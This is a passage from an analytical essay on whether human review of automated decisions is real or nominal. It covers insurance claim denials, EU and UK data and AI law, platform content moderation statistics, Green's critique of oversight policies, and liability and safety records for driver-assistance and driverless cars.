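The low cost of the tests does limit the harm. But the 94% is irrelevant, because the laws require a doctor to review denials, not payments. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter either, because a doctor who sees only that two codes don't match can't judge what the patient needed.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered for bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency. Cigna rejected van Terheyden's first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer who read his medical record overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

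Before PxDx, Cigna paid many of these claims without looking at them because a review cost more than the bill, so the system did not replace careful doctors. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list when it was paying every claim for that test. It expected to reject about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. The duty to review denials had not changed, but if the former employees are right, Cigna issued far more denials than before and met that duty only on paper.

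A federal judge let part of a lawsuit by patients go ahead in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Their insurance plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that an algorithm can't make that decision just because "a medical director pushes the button", and that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee it.

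At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also found that three of the people suing had never had a claim go through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

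### "Solely" automated and "meaningful" involvement

European data protection law has to deal with the same problem of nominal human review in every field. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Taken literally, "solely" encourages nominal review, because an organisation could avoid the rule by paying someone to approve decisions without examining them.

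Regulators have tried to prevent human review from being a formality. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 policy documents, including guidance on the GDPR. In that guidance, European regulators say that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator says that a "rubber-stamped" decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

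None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three common elements. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information. The list doesn't include having enough time, though a reviewer can't weigh much information in 1.2 seconds. Some of the guidance also treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. If the machine is accurate, reviewers could then have to overrule correct decisions to look independent.

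Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person merely signs off still counts as solely automated.

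The British change gives organisations less reason to add a token human check, since they can admit that a decision is automated and offer human review on request. But the people affected then have to notice mistakes themselves and complain.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

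These duties cover information and authority well, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or the share of mistakes overseers must catch. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

### YouTube without its reviewers

Social media platforms openly let software make many decisions alone. In 2020, the pandemic showed what can happen when a platform suddenly has far fewer people to check those decisions.

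YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos and sends them to human reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that the reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, so their review clearly had a real effect. When YouTube sent reviewers home in March 2020, it chose to let the software remove videos without review, knowing that this would take down some that broke no rules. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos online.

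The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and the numbers of appeals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
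| Videos reinstated | about 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Removals rose by 87% from the previous quarter, which is slightly less than the "more than doubled" that YouTube reported. They were only about 27% higher than in the same months of 2019, when YouTube removed just under 9 million videos, according to The Verge Today.

Neither baseline is ideal. The first quarter of 2020 may have been unusually quiet, and its last weeks fell during the pandemic. The 2019 figure avoids seasonal differences, but a year is long enough for YouTube's rules, software and users to change. One of these percentages is three times the other, so the apparent effect of losing the reviewers depends heavily on which one an article gives.

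The results of the appeals are better evidence of accuracy. In the first quarter, one appeal succeeded for every three that failed, and in the second, as many succeeded as failed. Owners of wrongly removed videos are presumably more likely to appeal than people who broke the rules. If that tendency stayed the same, the odds that a removal was wrong tripled. For example, if 2% of removals had been wrong before, about 6% were wrong afterwards. That would be more than 650,000 videos, of which only about 25% were restored.

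The 2% is an invented figure because nobody outside YouTube knows the true error rate. The appeals data have two weaknesses. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against the uploader's account) for videos that no person had reviewed, so uploaders had less reason to appeal. And in June 2020 Google stopped counting appeals against other measures, such as age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. If the first-quarter total still included some of those appeals, the success rate of appeals against removals rose by less than the table suggests.

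Besides changing the number of reviewers, YouTube searched more broadly for violent extremism and dangers to children, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Some of the mistakes therefore came from what YouTube set the software to look for, and YouTube might have made fewer if it had let the software act alone only on the clearest cases.

By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. The *Financial Times*, quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), reported that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos had broken no rules. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said computers can't match people's grasp of cultural context and nuance, according to YouGov.

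This was a relaxation rather than oversight erosion, because YouTube expected the drop in human checking and the rise in mistakes that followed. It noticed the harm within months, but only because people were still reviewing appeals.

### A person for the complaint but not for the removal

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes a similar arrangement permanent. Platforms may remove posts automatically, but users can complain. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, and the platform may not reach it "solely on the basis of automated means" (text as reprinted by Hannes Snellman).

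This puts people where they can probably do the most good, since a complaint is a sign that something may be wrong. But supervising a decision requires less involvement than making it, and a platform might argue that one employee overseeing software that answers 10,000 complaints a day meets the requirement. As with the GDPR, much depends on how strictly regulators read "solely".

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Act, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. That rate shows that the systems did not just confirm the first decision every time. It doesn't show whether people or better software made the reversals, or how many of the other 70% of complaints were justified.

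Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The platforms' own review evidently misses some clear mistakes. But these disputes are a small group, and many probably come from persistent users with strong cases, so the error rate across all complaints may be lower.

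A complaint also helps only if the reviewer learns something new from it. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary finding by the Commission that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not give users a compliant way to challenge its decisions, because users did not seem able to add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A reviewer who sees only the post that the software assessed may well repeat its mistake.

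### Fewer moderators at TikTok

Platforms' automation figures are easy to misread. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed. That figure covers only detection, and a person may still have made the decision to remove a video.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). Its number of moderators for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the latest report, although it rose by 64 in the most recent half-year.

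TikTok attributes the automation to its investment in technology that finds violations faster, according to Global Dating Insights. This investment explains why software can do more, but not why TikTok needed so many fewer people to handle appeals and difficult cases.

For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that checks had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct, according to an earlier Social Media Today article. If the same rate held in 2026, more than 2 million of the automatic removals were wrong. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals. TikTok has since begun to include comments in its totals, and the two accuracy figures may not measure the same thing, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the error rate tripled while removals nearly quadrupled.

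TikTok made about 98 million automatic removals in six months and had 3,738 moderators, which comes to roughly 26,000 removals each. In 1,000 working hours, a moderator would have more than two minutes for each one. Moderators also have to handle appeals, live streams and flagged posts that turn out to be harmless, but TikTok could still have people check far more than 6% of removals. Not doing so is partly a business decision.

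### Meta's case for replacing outside moderators

Meta announced a similar change in March 2026. It will rely less on contractors such as Accenture, which it has long paid to review posts by hand (Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026)). Meta wrote that its new systems, built on large language models, "consistently perform better than our current methods" (The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026)).

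TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that, in early tests, Meta's AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer errors. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that Meta also argues AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that people will still handle tasks such as account appeals and reports to the police.

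These are good reasons if the tests are representative. Reviewing violent images all day harms people, and tired moderators make mistakes too. But solicitation is only one category, and Meta chose which results to publish. Posts that depend on irony or local politics may be much harder for the software to judge, as Mohan found at YouTube.

Meta's published accuracy figure doesn't show how often its removals are wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But users post hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Because Meta takes no action on most posts, the percentage would be tiny even if a large part of its removals were wrong. The useful figure would be mistakes as a share of removals.

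According to the same report, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. When a moderator misunderstands a rule, the mistake affects only the posts that moderator sees, but a fault in shared software affects everyone at once.

A company that cuts reviewers still needs enough of them to measure how well its software works. Meta estimates how much harmful content remains online by having people label samples, and a change in reviewer training recently altered its estimate for nudity on Instagram. It plans to use AI for these measurements too. If the AI that enforces the rules and the AI that measures the results misclassify the same kind of post, the statistics will look good while the mistakes continue. In 2020, YouTube described human review as a check that improves its software over time.

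### When a questionnaire decides who gets a human review

Meta has also automated checks on its own products. Employees used to assess whether a new feature might invade privacy, harm minors or spread false information before Meta launched it. According to internal documents cited in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Ha's *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (2025) reports that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to conduct privacy reviews of its products.

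Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system assesses the risk. Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions, that people still handle complex cases, and that products in the EU go through a separate process (The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*). The privacy group EPIC objects that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact.

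Meta's reply is plausible, because most software updates are probably trivial. But the product team wants to launch, and its answers to the questionnaire help determine whether anyone else reviews the product. If the team overlooks a danger, it will describe the product as low-risk, and the experts who might have spotted the danger will never see the product. Meta could check for such mistakes by putting a random sample of supposedly low-risk products through a full human review.

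### Green's argument

Green makes a broader case against relying on human review. It concerns government algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whom to release before trial, and a person's judgement at the moment of each decision. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People can't reliably provide that oversight.
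3. The condition reassures lawmakers and the public, who then accept algorithms they would otherwise question.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to check.

Therefore, rules on human oversight make flawed algorithms look legitimate without correcting them.

The survey supports the first step. Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for meaningful human involvement.

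Green supports the claim that people can't provide the oversight with studies showing both too much trust in algorithms and too little. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's result sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Green also cites Bainbridge's point that people struggle to check a machine chosen because it outperforms them.

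Green's main example of false reassurance is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it does change sentences, it needs to be accurate, and a judge's discretion can't make it accurate.

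One example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms has exceptions. Green mentions one, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. YouTube's reviewers are another. They could watch the whole video and compare it with a written rule, whereas a judge has to guess whether a defendant will commit a crime. Human review seems more promising when the reviewer can see the evidence of a mistake than when nobody can know the right answer yet.

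Green also accepts that better design might help, for example by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Poor oversight can also be better than none. A reviewer who corrects 30 errors and introduces 10 leaves 20 fewer errors, even though a quarter of the changes were wrong.

The claim about false reassurance is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the oversight rule. They might have rejected the algorithm, as Green hopes, or used it with no human check. The Wisconsin ruling shows that judges found human discretion reassuring, but one case can't show how often that reassurance decides whether an algorithm is used.

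Oversight rules can also help expose a flawed system, because even a rule that a company satisfies only on paper can give outsiders grounds to demand its records. Patients could challenge Cigna's 1.2-second reviews in court because the plan and California law reserved the decision for a medical professional. Without such a duty, the speed would have been embarrassing but perhaps lawful. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee and several regulators were also examining the practice.

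Blame doesn't always fall on the frontline worker either. The patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who signed the letters. But Uber's test driver was convicted after prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company, which closely fits Green's pattern.

Green thinks that some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, are unjust however accurate they are, and that good oversight would only make them harder to oppose. This part of the argument is an objection to the tool's purpose, so it would apply even if people were excellent reviewers.

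Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to show by experiment that its staff can catch the algorithm's mistakes, and then get public approval. For a simple version of the experiment, an insurer could take 100 claims whose codes don't match but whose patient files show that the medical test was necessary, mix them into the normal batches, and count how many its doctors approve. Doctors who sign 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file would approve none of them.

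## Moving the duty from the person to the company

If people can't reliably catch a machine's mistakes, a law can stop requiring them to and instead make the company that built or runs the machine responsible. The erosion argument's last premise, that no other safeguard fills the gap when people disengage, is false if the company takes over the duty and performs it at least as well. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't watch the road, but that does no harm if the taxi avoids the crashes an attentive driver would have avoided.

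Naming a company in a statute doesn't guarantee safety. The company also needs a reason to spend money on it, and that depends largely on who pays for crashes.

### Who pays and who takes care

Suppose watching the road costs a driver 2 per trip in effort and prevents an average of 5 in crash losses. A driver who bears only a share *s* of those losses gains 5*s* by watching. If they consider only their own costs, they will watch only if:

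5*s* > 2, so *s* > 40%

If the carmaker or an insurer covers 70% of the loss, watching saves the driver just 1.5, which is less than it costs. The carmaker can do the same calculation for each safety feature:

| Precaution | Cost per trip | Loss prevented per trip | Share of the loss that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver watches the road | 2 | 5 | Over 40% |
| Maker fits a camera that monitors the driver | 1 | 4 | Over 25% |
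| Maker fits a better sensor | 3 | 4 | Over 75% |

The driver's watching, the camera and the sensor all prevent more loss than they cost, assuming their benefits can be added together. If the driver and the maker split the loss equally, the driver watches and the maker fits the camera but not the sensor. No division of the loss leads to all three precautions, because the maker will fit the sensor only if it bears more than 75% of the loss, and the driver stops watching when left with less than 25%.

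When the person has nothing useful to do, as in a driverless taxi, a law can put the entire loss from a crash on the company without making the passenger careless. At Levels 2 and 3, the driver still has a duty, so some of the loss needs to stay with the driver. Some always will, because a driver who ignores a takeover request may be hurt in a crash.

### When making the maker pay changes nothing

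The economist Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that even full liability for the maker may not make cars safer. In the model, every car drives itself and every crash involves two cars, each suffering $25,000 of harm. A buyer can pay $1,000 more for a safer car that has 0.025 fewer crashes. The safer car is worth the extra price to society because it saves 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250. But the buyer's own losses fall by only $625, which is less than the extra $1,000.

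Now suppose each maker must compensate the people in the other car, whether or not its own car was defective. The maker passes this cost to its customer through a per-mile fee. A safer car cuts the fee by $625, but the customer no longer gains from avoiding their own losses, because the other maker would have paid for them. The customer still saves only $625 and buys the less safe car.

| Rule | Buyer's saving from the $1,000 of extra safety | Does the buyer pay for it? | Distance travelled |
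|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $625 | No | Too much |
| Maker always compensates the other car | $625 | No | Too much |
| Maker compensates the other car only if its own is less safe than it should be | $4,375 | Yes | Too much |
| Maker always pays the damages to the state | $1,250 | Yes | About right |

Under the last rule, which Shavell favours, nobody compensates the buyer, so the buyer bears their own loss and also pays the fee that covers the other car's loss. Each side faces the full $50,000. This also removes the limit in the earlier example, where the driver's and maker's shares could not add up to more than 100%. The drawbacks are that victims must rely on their own insurance and that both parties to a crash would save money by hiding it. Shavell thinks hiding a crash would be hard because self-driving cars record their movements electronically.

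The finding that liability makes no difference depends on buyers knowing exactly how safe each car is. If they don't, liability matters, because a maker that pays nothing for crashes has little reason to add safety that buyers won't notice. The finding also doesn't apply to pedestrians, who suffer nearly all the harm when a car hits them and don't pay the carmaker a fee. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well in such cases, if victims must also take reasonable care.

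Fault rules also require a court to know what the company should have done. Shavell doubts that judges can set good standards for questions such as whether a sensor should detect black ice. A company that pays for every crash, even when it is not at fault, has a reason to look for improvements that no court would think of.

### Britain's authorised company

The immunity of Britain's user-in-charge will cover only how the car drives itself, not matters such as insurance. The Automated Vehicles Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for the driving. This company must ensure the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, and must have the money and competence to do so.

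If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under the separate 2018 insurance law, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

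Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, cars with no user-in-charge need a licensed operator to monitor them remotely, according to AustriaTech's *Evolving Legal Frameworks* (2024). The Act also reserves certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, so a company can't market an unauthorised car as self-driving and then blame the buyer for relying on that claim.

These rules make the company, rather than the driver, responsible for what only the company can do. But they rely on the regulator noticing when a company fails to meet its duties, and because the rules aren't fully in force, nobody knows how often the regulator will notice.

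### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law on Level 4 vehicles keeps a person involved from outside the car. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes this technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant supervision. If it reaches its limits, it must stop in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights, whether or not the supervisor reacts.

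The law divides the other duties between the owner, who handles maintenance and updates, and the manufacturer, which assesses risks, provides training and watches for hacking. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand data such as the vehicle's speed, location and alternative manoeuvres.

The supervisor's job is much easier than supervising a Level 2 car, because the supervisor doesn't have to notice a hazard within seconds and the vehicle must have safeguards against a manoeuvre that would endanger others. It resembles the kind of arrangement Bainbridge considered safer, in which a person can stop the process and think.

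Switzerland has a similar role. AustriaTech reports that anyone who steers the vehicle remotely counts as the driver there, but an operator who suggests a manoeuvre does not. Blame then depends on how much control the person had.

### The moral crumple zone

The law doesn't always draw that line. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

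One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. They lost control. They made serious errors, but in a situation that the airline and manufacturer had designed. The Uber case fits the same pattern, since prosecutors charged the test driver and not the company.

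Elish's crumple zone idea is a warning about incomplete transfers. If a company takes over the driving but the person keeps the legal duty, the person bears the loss but can't prevent much of it. In the earlier example, the driver bears a large share of the loss but has no precaution worth 5, while the maker has useful precautions but bears too little of the loss to take them. Even a good transfer can create a new crumple zone inside the company, where a technical supervisor who approves one bad manoeuvre over a poor video link would be an obvious person to blame.

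### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of roughly $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is listed as pending in the Eleventh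 Circuit.

Tesla's supporters stress McGee's own conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) points out that he had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the system. It also disputes the three features that the victims' lawyers said the car should have had:

- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
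- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

The Chamber says that these features were not customary in 2019, that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms, and that the verdict amounts to an "innovation tax" on companies that add safety technology. The concern about false alarms is reasonable, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. The argument about custom is weaker for the driver-facing camera and the limit to mapped motorways, because General Motors had offered both in one system since 2017, although only on one Cadillac model. McGee might still have reached for the phone without Autopilot, in which case neither feature would have helped.

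McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. He had plenty of control, and the jury gave him most of the responsibility, as Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises. But the verdict shows that a driver can be obviously at fault without taking all the blame. Tesla's marketing had played down the driver's role. A 2016 promotional video, which turned out to be staged, said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

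The effect on design depends on what Tesla pays across all such crashes. It owes $243 million in this case, nearly twice the victims' loss. If only one comparable crash in ten led to a payment this large and the others cost Tesla nothing, it would bear about 19% of the total loss, too little to justify even the camera in the earlier example. But Tesla has also paid to settle other cases, including one in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a fire engine in 2023 (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate its actual share of the losses.

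That share may still change. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $130 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems failed in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

### Remote assistance

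A driverless taxi company has no driver to share the blame with, but it still employs people to help the cars. In remote assistance, a car that cannot determine what to do sends a request to someone in a control centre, who looks at its camera images and responds. This person usually gives the car guidance instead of steering it.

The number of cars per assistant affects how long a car must wait. Suppose 100 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and a request takes two minutes on average. That is 40 minutes of work per hour, which one person could in theory handle. But requests arrive at random, so they sometimes pile up. Standard queueing formulas give these results:

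| Assistants for 100 cars | Share of time each is busy | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 33% | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 22% | 2 seconds |

Four minutes is a long time to block a junction, so the company needs assistants who are idle most of the time. Even three assistants would not be enough if one problem made all the cars need help at once. If each car made one request an hour, there would be 200 minutes of work every hour. Three assistants can do at most 180, so the queue would keep growing.

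In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human assistant to confirm. Waymo later said a surge in these requests had delayed the answers. A regulator that looked only at the number of cars per assistant on an ordinary day would have missed the problem.

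Remote assistance also helps only when the car detects that it needs help. If the car classifies a closed lane as open, that error will not trigger a request.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo is the best test of a full transfer because it has by far the longest public record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

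| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The injury benchmark includes an upward correction because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. The reduction varies by type of crash, from 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections to 48% for front-to-rear collisions, many of which the driver behind may have caused.

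An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for most people to report, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

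Both studies compare Waymo with the average for all drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Still, a reduction of around 80% in injury crashes is strong evidence against the premise that nothing can replace the attentive driver, at least on city streets.

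### The freeway ban

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

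Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo already knew about the fault. In June it had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software could take them into a closed freeway construction zone, and in May it had recalled thousands that could drive onto flooded roads (Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026)). A software recall can correct every car at once, which driver training cannot do, but an incomplete correction leaves the fault in every car. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had continued to enter construction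 zones despite corrective action.

Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, and without knowing how often, nobody can say that Waymo's cars are worse at avoiding them. The ban is still easy to defend, because road workers rely on a closed lane being empty and gain little from a lower crash rate elsewhere. Koopman and Widen warn that a good overall record can hide this kind of shift in risk.

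Nobody was hurt, so Waymo had no injured victims to compensate, and a count of injury crashes would not have revealed a problem. Both liability and crash statistics follow harm. The safeguard in this case was a regulator that could restrict a permit based on near misses.

### Taking out the brake pedal

The US proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement, which Law360 reported in June 2026, may be only a first step. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, questioned whether driverless cars need manual controls at all.

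A passenger can't take over a vehicle that has no pedals or steering wheel. This removes a possible safeguard, but it also keeps the passenger from becoming a moral crumple zone, since nobody can reasonably blame them for failing to brake without a pedal. The company can also no longer rely on a passenger to intervene in its safety case.

Removing manual controls from a taxi designed never to have a driver takes little away from its passengers. They often sit in the back, may not know how to drive, and would have to recognise an emergency within seconds. A button for requesting a safe stop would give them some control without requiring any skill. Manual controls are more useful after a breakdown, when police or firefighters may need to move a car that has lost its connection to the control centre. They matter most in a privately owned car that drives itself on some roads and needs a driver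 on others. Removing the pedal from such a car would leave the person unable to perform a duty they still have.

### When the transfer works

A company is a good substitute for a human watcher if it can detect failures, bears their cost, and answers to a regulator that has the data to check its performance. The cases differ on all three:

| Case | Can the company detect the failure? | Does it bear the cost? | Can a regulator check and act? |
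|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's injury crashes | Yes, from the car's sensors and crash reports | To a large extent, as owner and operator | Partly, because crash reports are compulsory but mileage is voluntary |
| Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes | Yes, but its corrections did not stop them | Through lost business after the ban | Yes, California restricted the permit |
| Tesla's Autopilot in the Benavides crash | Not reliably, without a camera on the driver | A third of the compensation, plus punitive damages under appeal | Only to a limited extent, with no US standard for driver monitoring |
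| British authorised companies | They will have to | Through fines and possible loss of authorisation | The powers exist on paper but are untested |

Waymo satisfies these conditions best, partly by choice. Federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars have driven or whether a person was supervising, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. IIHS also counted ten crashes involving cars from Waymo's rival Zoox that a driver would probably have reported to the police. If Zoox's cars had driven ten million miles, their rate would be one crash per million miles, lower than Waymo's 1.28, but if they had driven only one million, it would be ten, more than twice the human rate of 4.06 that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives. Compulsory mileage reports would show which rate is closer to the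 truth, and reports of cars entering closed lanes would reveal dangers that don't yet appear in any crash count.
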